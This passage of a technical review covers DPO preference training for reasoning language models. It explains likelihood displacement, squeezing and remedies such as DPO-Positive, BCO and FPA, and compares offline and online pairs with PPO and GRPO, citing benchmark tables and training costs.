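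| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89% | 74% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point, but A gains nine, mostly from B and C. Pushing down A raises the probabilities of all the others. If a chosen response had B at the same position, training would also push B up, which would more than offset its loss. After the two responses diverge, however, no chosen token shares a context with a rejected one.

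This is one reason the source of the responses matters. Responses from another model, or from an old copy of this one, are more likely to contain tokens to which the current model assigns low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the effect also grows during training, because DPO itself makes the rejected responses improbable. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

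### Why reasoning pairs are prone to it

The gradient of DPO's loss shows when a chosen response loses probability. A small update moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c)\propto\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_r)\propto g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2$$

Suppose g_c has length 1, g_r has length 1.5, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and that of the rejected response by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05, so the margin still grows by 0.85. For the chosen response to lose probability, the two gradients must point in similar directions and the rejected one must be larger.

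Reasoning pairs often meet both conditions. A right and a wrong solution share symbols, calculations and whole steps. After the two diverge, the updates to these shared parts no longer cancel exactly, so lowering a step's probability in the wrong solution also lowers it in the right one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* calls this gradient entanglement. It compares MATH solutions, chat responses and one-word film-review labels, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The updates from chosen and rejected responses opposed each other most strongly on MATH, where the wrong solutions also had consistently larger gradients.

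Pal and colleagues, who introduced the remedy DPO-Positive in 2024, had suggested that displacement comes from pairs that differ by only a few edits. On chat data, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits did not predict it. A score based on the model's hidden embeddings did:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h^{c}_k,\ \sum_k h^{r}_k\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h^{c}_k\Big\|^2$$

Here h_k is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token k. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. The researchers trained models on 512-pair sets with different scores, and the sets with higher scores always produced larger falls in the preferred response's probability. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected response, because embeddings tend to point in similar directions and a longer response adds more of them. This suggests the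 problem could be worse on reasoning data, where wrong answers are often thousands of tokens longer, but the researchers did not test the score on such data.

They also showed how harmful displacement can be. When they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, using its own responses, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss. Right and wrong answers differ more clearly than two refusals do, so training a reasoning model on them will not necessarily cause such a large drop.

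### Adding a likelihood term

The most common remedy trains the model to imitate the chosen response while it learns from the pair. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The researchers started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K, and the researchers made ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution. They set α to 1 and β to 0.1. They ran similar experiments on science questions (ARC-Challenge) and competition problems (MATH). The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

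| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating right answers only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO after imitating right answers | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Adding the likelihood term to DPO raised GSM8K accuracy by 11.3 percentage points over DPO alone on the same pairs. Training the model to imitate the correct answers before DPO did not have the same effect. Further rounds of training, each using new solutions from the latest model, brought accuracy to 81.6% on GSM8K, 86.7% on ARC-Challenge and 20.8% on MATH.

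These scores are out of date, but the comparison between the losses still matters. Qwen3-4B-Base, a much smaller model, gets 75.5% on GSM8K before any such training.

Changes in log-probability only partly explain the gains from adding the likelihood term to DPO. On GSM8K, the log-probabilities of chosen solutions fell under DPO alone but rose with the term. On MATH, Pang and colleagues report that these log-probabilities barely rose under DPO alone, yet the term still added more than five points. Imitation alone achieved most of that gain, so the term may have helped mainly by teaching the model good solutions rather than by keeping their probability from falling.

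The likelihood term is also weak at first on long responses. For a 1,000-token solution, it pushes up the log-probability with a weight of 0.001, while DPO starts with a weight of 0.05. The likelihood term becomes stronger than DPO only when the margin passes 4.6, or 6.9 for a 10,000-token solution. A developer who takes α from an experiment with short solutions may therefore need to raise it for long ones.

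### A penalty or a separate target

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

With λ at 50 and β at 0.1, when a chosen response's probability is below its starting value, training pushes it up 501 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's probability down. The penalty vanishes once the chosen response's probability returns to its starting value. As a result, in a toy example in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the chosen response's probability neither fell nor rose, while the rejected one's went to zero. Using a likelihood term instead of the penalty gave more desirable behaviour in the same example.

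*Surgical Post-Training* proposes to judge each response separately. With ρ as the implicit reward, its simpler loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(\rho_c)-\log\sigma(-\rho_r)$$

A large fall in the wrong answer's probability can no longer make up for a fall in the right answer's. The BCO variant subtracts a moving average δ of the implicit rewards from both ρ_c and ρ_r, so training does not stall when all the rewards rise together. The next table shows these losses applied to the opening example, in which the right solution fell by 20 and the wrong one by 50.

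| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 0.993 | 0.369 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 50 | 0.693 | 997 |
| BCE | 1.386 | 2.134 |
| BCO, with δ at the pair's average | 1.386 | 0.403 |

DPO-Positive and BCE rule out this outcome. The likelihood term penalizes it only slightly, because dividing by length turns a fall of 20 into a penalty of 0.02. BCO no longer prevents it if both rewards fall together, because δ falls with them. A fixed target for the margin, as in IPO, would not help either, because it limits the gap between the two responses but not how far both can fall. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

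In the *Surgical Post-Training* experiments, which use this loss, Qwen3-8B attempted maths problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. The corrected solution became the chosen response, and the original became the rejected one. The table shows the results of training on about 4,000 such pairs. IFEval tests whether the model still follows instructions.

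| Training | Average of six maths benchmarks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating corrected solutions | 50.5% | 80.0% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 84.7% |
| BCE | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| BCO | 52.1% | 84.8% |

The paper uses DPO's lack of progress in maths as part of its case against relative ranking. During the DPO run, the implicit reward of the chosen solutions stopped growing while that of the rejected ones fell sharply, which fits that argument. But too low a learning rate could also leave accuracy unchanged. In the *Future Policy Approximation* experiments, DPO raised the average accuracy of a different Qwen model by only 0.4 points at a learning rate of 0.000001, compared with 9.1 points at 0.000005.

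Imitation alone accounts for most of the maths gain, so Gemini's corrections are responsible for much of that gain. The advantage of separate targets is clearer on IFEval, where imitation lowered the score. In a separate comparison, which used different figures for the new method from those above, the new method scored slightly higher in maths than DPO plus a likelihood term, with 26.0% against 24.6% on AIME 2024, 19.3% against 18.9% on AIME 2025, and 67.0% against 66.5% on AMC 2023. The gap was larger on IFEval, at 84.1% against 81.5%.

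### Weakening the push on wrong answers

Another approach is to stop lowering a wrong answer's probability before correct answers lose probability too. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* builds on the method described earlier that scores each response +1 or −1. That method weights each response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so a wrong answer gets a smaller weight as it becomes less likely. By the time its weight is small, the steps it shares with correct answers may already have lost probability too.

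Future Policy Approximation (FPA) instead estimates where training is heading. It continues the change from the reference model to the current model by a factor λ:

$$\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\propto\frac{\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})^{1+\lambda}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})^{\lambda}}$$

The weight of a response is then the geometric mean of its token probabilities under this estimate. Suppose a wrong answer's average token probability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7. With λ at 2, its weight is roughly 0.7 × (0.7/0.8)² = 0.54 instead of 0.7. At an average of 0.5, it would be about 0.2. (These figures ignore the rescaling that makes the estimated probabilities sum to one.)

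The experiments also tested the older remedies on the same data. The table shows the maths averages for these remedies and FPA, along with those given earlier for DPO and individual scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 45.3% | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 47.2% | 25.0% |
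| Individual scores | 46.3% | 47.4% | 29.7% |
| Individual scores with FPA | 51.8% | 49.4% | 30.9% |

The likelihood term did not improve any of the three models by more than 0.1 points, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base. Changing α did not close that gap. The term may have failed to help because imitation was a much weaker method here than in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, where it beat DPO. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on right answers alone gave 40.8%, seven points below DPO. DPO-Positive helped one model and badly hurt another.

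FPA did best on all three. Over three training runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 50.9%, compared with 47.0% for DPO and 46.7% for individual scores without FPA. On programming benchmarks, it led DPO by only about 1.3 points. The solutions were at most 2,048 tokens long, so it is still unclear whether FPA helps with much longer reasoning.

The explanation for FPA's success is less certain. The paper attributes a major part of the gain to weaker pushes on wrong answers, yet applying FPA only to wrong answers raised the average from 46.3% to 47.9%, less than a third of the full gain. Applying it only to right answers cut the average to 18.6%. The combination matters because right answers keep a high weight only if the pushes on wrong answers do not drag them down. Halving the penalty on wrong answers, without FPA, lowered the average to 45.1%. Accuracy also depends on λ more than the paper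 suggests. It was 48.7% at λ = 1, 51.8% at 2 and 47.4% at 5.

Other researchers have weakened the downward push within DPO. *MaPPO* (2025) uses prior knowledge about the responses to soften this push, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* changes the optimiser to counter the squeezing effect.

### When a fall is harmless

In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall in probability is to be expected. Let d(y) be the difference between a response's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Its average over responses from the reference model is

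$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[d(y)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

Any change to the model therefore makes the reference model's own responses less likely on average. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, those responses resemble its typical output, so their log-probability should fall. This matches the GSM8K curves, which fell further when DPO followed such fine-tuning. Accuracy was only 1.5 points lower, so the size of the fall did not reliably indicate how much accuracy was lost.

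The argument is weaker for pairs from a verifier. The average log-probability over all responses must fall, but the wrong ones can account for the whole fall. If the pass rate is 50% and β is 0.1, the ideal model almost doubles the probability of every right answer, raising its log-probability by 0.69, and lowers the log-probability of every wrong answer by about 9.3. It would not lower the log-probability of right answers by 20.

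A correct answer can lose probability without lowering the pass rate if that probability moves to other correct answers. The remedies may also be unnecessary when the model trains on fresh samples. Lanchantin and colleagues found no gain from the likelihood term in that setting.

### Which curves to log

A developer should log the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separately, measured as changes from the reference model. Their difference, the margin, hides the problem. It helps to do this on held-out problems as well, because the loss directly trains the answers in the training pairs. Together with the pass rate on new samples, the curves suggest what is happening:

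| Right answers | Wrong answers | Pass rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or slightly up | Down | Up | Training is working |
| Down | Down faster | Steady or up | Probability is moving to other right answers |
| Down | Down faster | Down | Harmful displacement |
| Up | Up | Little change | The model is imitating without learning to avoid errors |

The last pattern is a risk when the likelihood term is too strong. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, training only to imitate correct answers also raised the probability of wrong answers, almost to the level of the correct ones.

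A training run can start well and fail later. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes DPO runs in which the chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely, while responses outside the training data gained probability. In a long run with individual scores in the *Future Policy Approximation* (FPA) experiments, the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers fell together, and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply at around 14,000 steps. Training with FPA on right answers alone made a model collapse, and the size of the gradient jumped at the same time.

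That jump comes too late to serve as a warning. The developer should act when the probability of the right answers keeps falling and the pass rate stops improving. The options are to return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate, to generate fresh pairs, or to try one of the remedies on a short run. If new samples also contain more repeated phrases, squeezing is a likely cause, and generating fresh pairs is the natural first choice.

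## Fixed pairs, fresh pairs and reinforcement learning compared

The choice between old and fresh responses appears to matter more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Early comparisons changed both at once and gave DPO a poor reputation on tasks with a verifier.

### Two comparisons from 2024

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Code Llama, a family of programming models, on competition problems. In PPO training, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. The table shows the share of problems that the 34-billion-parameter model solved. On CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, tried them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. On APPS, which has three levels of difficulty, it had five attempts per problem.

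| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO on pairs from the dataset | 0.0% | – | – | – |
| DPO on the model's own programs | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

A score of zero means training broke the model, which had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. The first set of pairs came from right and wrong programs supplied with the dataset, so they probably contained many tokens that the model would rarely write. Some of the pairs for APPS also included programs the model hadn't written. The model wrote five programs per problem, and if all five failed, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. At a pass rate of 5%, that would happen 77% of the time.

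A test with the 13-billion-parameter model also suggests that the source of the data matters. DPO averaged 12.8% on APPS when it started from a model already fine-tuned on similar programs, but 0.24% from the pretrained model. PPO, which trains on programs the model generates during training, reached 15.1% from the fine-tuned model and 13.8% from the pretrained one.

The researchers also tuned PPO more carefully. It ran for 16 passes through the data, while DPO ran for one because its performance was already getting worse. Basic PPO cut the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. It overtook fine-tuning on those problems only after the researchers normalised the advantages and enlarged the batches, which raised the score to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one added another two points. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did no better than fine-tuning even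 with these changes.

On a safety dataset, fresh pairs closed most of the gap between DPO and PPO. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time after DPO on fixed pairs, 86.7% after one round of new pairs and 99.7% after two. PPO reached 99.6%, and its answers were much more helpful.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods more fairly, though without a verifier. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on five preference datasets. DPO learned from the pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks, a small but statistically significant difference. It scored 1.3 points higher than DPO in reasoning and 2.9 higher in coding, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

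Those averages depend heavily on individual datasets. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, a set of model-written responses. With Nectar, DPO scored 45.8 and PPO scored 51.2. The choice of dataset also mattered far more than the algorithm. DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

PPO's clearest advantage was that it could use prompts without labelled responses. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, and training on prompts from GSM8K raised it to 62%. Ivison and colleagues also found that PPO-trained models were far more likely to reason step by step on maths problems, which may explain part of the gain.

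### The same model with fresher and fresher samples

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the model, the problems and the verifier the same and varied how often they updated the model that wrote the responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a collection of competition mathematics, with responses of at most 2,048 tokens. The table gives percentage accuracies on three tests, with reported standard errors in brackets.

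| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

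Offline DPO raised Math500 scores by about six points, and the other four methods raised them by 10 to 12. Those four did not rank in a consistent order. DPO with samples up to 100 updates old did as well as DPO with new samples at every update, and both matched GRPO.

The standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points come from 50 answers to each problem. They look like the spread between single passes, since one pass through 500 problems at 50% accuracy has a sampling error of up to 2.2 points. The average of 50 passes would be about seven times as precise. But none of these figures covers variation between training runs, so a one-point difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

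This result is strong evidence against the claim that training on preference pairs cannot exploit verifiable rewards. Online DPO learned as much from only pairs of one right and one wrong answer as GRPO did from whole groups. Offline DPO learned less, though it used the same pair format and loss.

The evidence covers one 8-billion-parameter model and short solutions. Implicit rewards are summed over tokens, so with 10,000-token solutions, about five times the limit used here, margins could grow much faster between refreshes. A higher learning rate would also make samples go stale sooner, so refreshing every 100 updates might not be often enough. Results could also differ for larger models, or in runs long enough for the model's outputs to lose most of their variety.

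### The reference model changed too

The maths runs differed in how they handled the reference model, as well as in whether they used fresh samples. Offline DPO kept the reference model frozen, while semi-online and online DPO updated it together with the model that generated the responses.

With a refresh at every update, the reference model and the trained model are identical whenever a new pair arrives. The margin is then always zero, the gradient weight is always 0.5, and each update follows

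$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_c-g_r)$$

The logistic curve no longer has any effect, and β only scales the step. On average, the resulting update points in the same direction as GRPO's for each problem. Offline DPO has that property only at its first update, but online DPO keeps it throughout training. The close match between online DPO and GRPO is therefore much less surprising than their different formulas suggest.

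Refreshing the reference model also prevents the gradient weight from collapsing on long responses, because each refresh resets the margins to zero. With a refresh every 100 updates, margins can still grow between refreshes. However, nothing keeps the model near its starting point when the reference is refreshed.

The maths table therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from fresh samples and how much from the moving reference. A run on fixed pairs with a regularly refreshed reference model would help separate the two effects. The chat experiments also help, because Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model frozen in all of them. A reward model scored each response. GRPO used these scores directly, while DPO used them only to pick the best and worst responses. The table gives the chat results as judged by GPT-4o.

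| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples alone made a large difference here. Discarding the size of the score gaps did no clear harm, since online DPO led on one benchmark and GRPO on the other. With an older GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO led on both.

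### Collapses and attempted improvements

Online DPO with a frozen reference model tended to shorten a model's maths answers until they were useless, and faster training made this more likely. Validation scores fell as the answers got shorter. At the start, the model's short answers were more often right than its long ones, so the preference pairs rewarded brevity. Its answers also clustered at very short and very long lengths, which Lanchantin and colleagues suspect contributed to the collapse. When they refreshed the reference model, answers gradually grew longer instead.

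Entropy also collapsed in every online and semi-online maths run, with both DPO and GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers saw no such fall with offline DPO, but they could have missed one because they measured its entropy on responses from the starting model. Low entropy makes answers less varied, so fewer problems produce both right and wrong answers, which could eventually stall a long run. Rewarding higher entropy did not reliably keep entropy stable.

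DPO runs also diverged suddenly. A setting in the Adam optimiser reduced the problem. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and of its square, here written m̂ and v̂, and changes the parameter by

$$-\,\text{learning rate}\times\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

The constant ε usually only prevents division by zero. With ε at 10⁻⁸, a parameter with a tiny, steady gradient of 0.000001 still moves 99% of a full step. With ε at 10⁻⁴, the value used for maths, it moves only 1%. A larger ε therefore stops the optimiser from magnifying gradients that are mostly noise. It also slows training, which a higher learning rate can offset.

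Several attempts to improve the loss made no difference:

- **A likelihood term on the chosen answer.** The probability of right answers hardly fell during these runs, so the term had little to correct.
- **All pairs instead of one.** The researchers paired every right answer with every wrong one and averaged the losses. Results stayed about the same. *GroupDPO* (2026) did report gains from whole groups on maths, so the benefit may depend on the model or the training setup.
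- **DPO and GRPO together.** Adding a small amount of GRPO's loss to the loss on all pairs did not change the reward or the entropy noticeably.
- **Larger groups for GRPO.** Math500 accuracy was 55.7% with four responses per prompt, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with 12.

The training prompts mattered more than these variations. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat after maths left it at 33.3%, while training on maths after chat raised it to 54.7%. A mixture of both kinds of prompt gave 57.3%, close to the result for maths alone, and still improved chat performance.

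### Models that think before they answer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on models that write out their thinking before a reply in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). They used about 7,500 chat prompts and a reward model that scored only the reply. The table gives averages over seven tests of chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge. The first four models had already learned the format from examples, and the last two had no fine-tuning of any kind.

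| Starting model | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, fine-tuned | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 1.4 | 4.3 | 25.6 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained only | 10.6 | 22.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |

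GRPO led DPO by three to six points on the fine-tuned models and by much more on the others. But GRPO again trained on fresh samples, while DPO trained on old ones. Bhaskar and colleagues call their DPO "on-policy" because the pairs came from the model itself, but they drew all the responses from the initial model before training began, so it is offline DPO in the terms used here.

The drawback of fixed pairs is clearest in the pretrained models. These models did not naturally write in the required format, so many fixed pairs probably compared a bad response with a worse one. GRPO could reinforce better responses as soon as the model produced them. Fresh samples did not always help, though, since PPO left the pretrained Qwen model slightly worse than it started.

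GRPO had almost no lead on mathematics, which the training did not target. The four fine-tuned models averaged 46.3% on MATH-500 before this training, 48.0% after DPO, 47.8% after PPO and 48.5% after GRPO, and differences this small could be due to chance.

The experiment also provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because the main Llama model's thinking averaged about 260 tokens. The step-level method of Xiong, Payani and Fekri, described earlier, used longer solutions, but its separate planning component makes it hard to compare cleanly with reinforcement learning. A direct test would repeat the maths experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues with a limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens.

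### Coverage: grading what the model now writes

Suppose training leads a model to adopt a flawed shortcut it never used before, and the shortcut now appears in 10% of its answers. If the model writes eight new answers to a prompt, there is a 57% chance at least one contains the shortcut, and a verifier can then mark that answer wrong. A fixed dataset from the starting model contains no example of the shortcut, so none of its pairs can teach the model to stop using it.

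Fresh samples also reflect the model's current ability. When the model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight sampled answers include both a right and a wrong one 34% of the time. If the pass rate later rises to 30%, that chance becomes 94%. An offline dataset built at the earlier pass rate would still leave out most of these problems, although they are now the right difficulty for the model.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a theory of this in terms of coverage. If μ is the distribution from which the training responses came, the coverage of a model π depends on the largest value of

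$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A large ratio means the model often writes text that is rare in the data. The paper proves that offline methods such as DPO need this ratio to be bounded for every model that training could produce. Reinforcement learning needs this bound only for models within a certain divergence of the reference model.

Reinforcement learning penalizes divergence from the reference model, measured on the current model's own responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference model scores at least 0 on the full objective (reward minus β times divergence), because its divergence from itself is zero. The best model must score at least as well, and its reward is at most 1, so β times its divergence cannot exceed 1. With β at 0.1, the divergence is at most 10. DPO measures log-ratios only on the responses in its dataset, so probability can move to other responses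 without raising the loss.

Xu and colleagues' three-response example in the first section is an extreme case, because in it DPO can move probability to a response that is absent from the data and that the reference model never produces. *The Importance of Online Data* proposes a compromise called HyPO. It applies DPO's loss to fixed pairs and adds a divergence penalty measured on fresh responses, which need no labels.

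This theory fits the chat results better than the maths results. In the maths runs, GRPO's penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, so the same argument limits the divergence to 1,000, which rules out very little. Online DPO kept moving its reference model. The more likely explanation for the maths results is the simpler one from the shortcut example, that the verifier graded whatever the model had started to write.

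### When checking is easier than writing

With human preferences, the benefit of fresh samples is harder to explain. PPO did better than DPO in experiments by Ivison and colleagues, although under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same model. The reward model used in PPO learns only from the recorded pairs, so the new responses it scores add no information about what people want. DPO learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model.

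*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proposes that offline DPO needs more data than reinforcement learning because checking an answer can be simpler than generating one. In Sudoku, for example, the rule for checking a completed grid fits in a sentence, but a procedure for filling one in is much more complicated. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from a modest number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only models that do well under some simple rule. Offline DPO searches among all models that fit the pairs, including many that fit them for complicated and accidental reasons, so it needs more data to find a good one.

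If this explanation is right, online training should help little when judging a response is as hard as writing it. The explanation also helps explain why a larger reward model improved GSM8K results, since a better checker gives reinforcement learning a better target. A reward model can also label fresh pairs for DPO, as it did in the chat experiments above, so the explanation does not show that the loss must be PPO's or GRPO's.

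The puzzle does not arise with a maths verifier, which already has the correct answers and so does not have to learn anything from the pairs. Each new response it grades adds information that the fixed dataset lacked. A verifier is so useful here because checking an answer is easier than generating one. It should keep grading new responses because the fixed dataset covers only some of the responses the model can produce.

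### Costs and choices

All these methods follow the same sequence of steps, and a developer can make most of the choices independently.

| Step | Offline DPO | Semi-online or online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write responses | Once, with the starting model | Throughout, with a regularly refreshed model | Throughout, usually with the current model |
| Grade them | Before training, by people or programs | During training, usually by a program | During training, usually by a program |
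| Choose what to train on | One or more pairs per prompt | One or more pairs per prompt | The whole group |
| Set the baseline | Frozen reference model | Frozen or refreshed reference model | Average score of the group |

Training on pairs saves some computation. A common rule of thumb is that reading or writing a token takes 2 arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. The table assumes that a model writes eight responses of equal length to a prompt, and gives the operations per parameter for each token of response length.

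| Work | GRPO on all eight | DPO on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the responses | 16 | 16 |
| Running the reference model | 16 | 4 |
| Training | 48 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 32 |

By this count, DPO needs 40% of the arithmetic, but it saves less than 60% of the time, because a model must write its tokens one after another but can process a finished response all at once. In the PPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, writing responses took more than 95% of the total time. If that share applied here, cutting the training work by three-quarters would save less than 4% of the total. Better software has changed the balance since then. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and only 8 for writing responses, although they added more for the mixture of maths and chat.

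With offline DPO, the developer can generate all the responses in advance, on whatever hardware is free, and reuse them to compare several losses or learning rates. An online run needs new responses for each setting the developer tries. If offline DPO uses each response only once, it needs as many responses as online training.

Semi-online DPO has some of the benefits of both fixed and fresh pairs. If the model that generates responses is refreshed every 100 updates, and each update uses 64 prompts, the same version of the model can answer 6,400 prompts in parallel while training continues. This matters most for long chains of thought. If most responses in a batch have 5,000 tokens but one has 30,000, fully online training has to wait for the longest one before the next update. Semi-online training lets other machines keep working on later prompts in the meantime.

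## Where preference pairs fit in training a reasoning model

DeepSeek-R1, which made reinforcement learning central to training reasoning models in January 2025, had no preference-pair stage. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) outlines how DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek first applied GRPO to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning, then used the result, R1-Zero, to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run. That run had four stages: fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, fine-tuning on selected responses, and more reinforcement learning.

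Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) write in *Olmo 3* that most recent teams building open reasoning models had skipped preference training. They name SmolLM3, which went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning, as an exception. Light-R1, EXAONE Deep and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, also from 2025, were also trained on preference pairs. The Olmo 3 report is especially useful because it compares results with and without preference training.

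### Olmo 3 Think

The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025, along with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. After pre-training, it went through three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning** on about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning written mainly by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
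2. **DPO** on 150,000 pairs for the smaller model and 200,000 for the larger one, with the length-normalised loss.
3. **Reinforcement learning** with a modified GRPO on about 105,000 prompts in maths, programming, instruction following and chat.

Ettinger and colleagues made each pair by giving the same prompt to two Qwen3 reasoning models. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and the 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. They did not use a verifier or a judge to label the pairs, so the smaller model's response may sometimes have been better. This method is called delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality between the two responses.

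The table gives the larger model's scores after each stage. Olmo 3.1 is the same model after a longer reinforcement learning run. OMEGA tests mathematics, ZebraLogic tests logic puzzles and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
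| ZebraLogic | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
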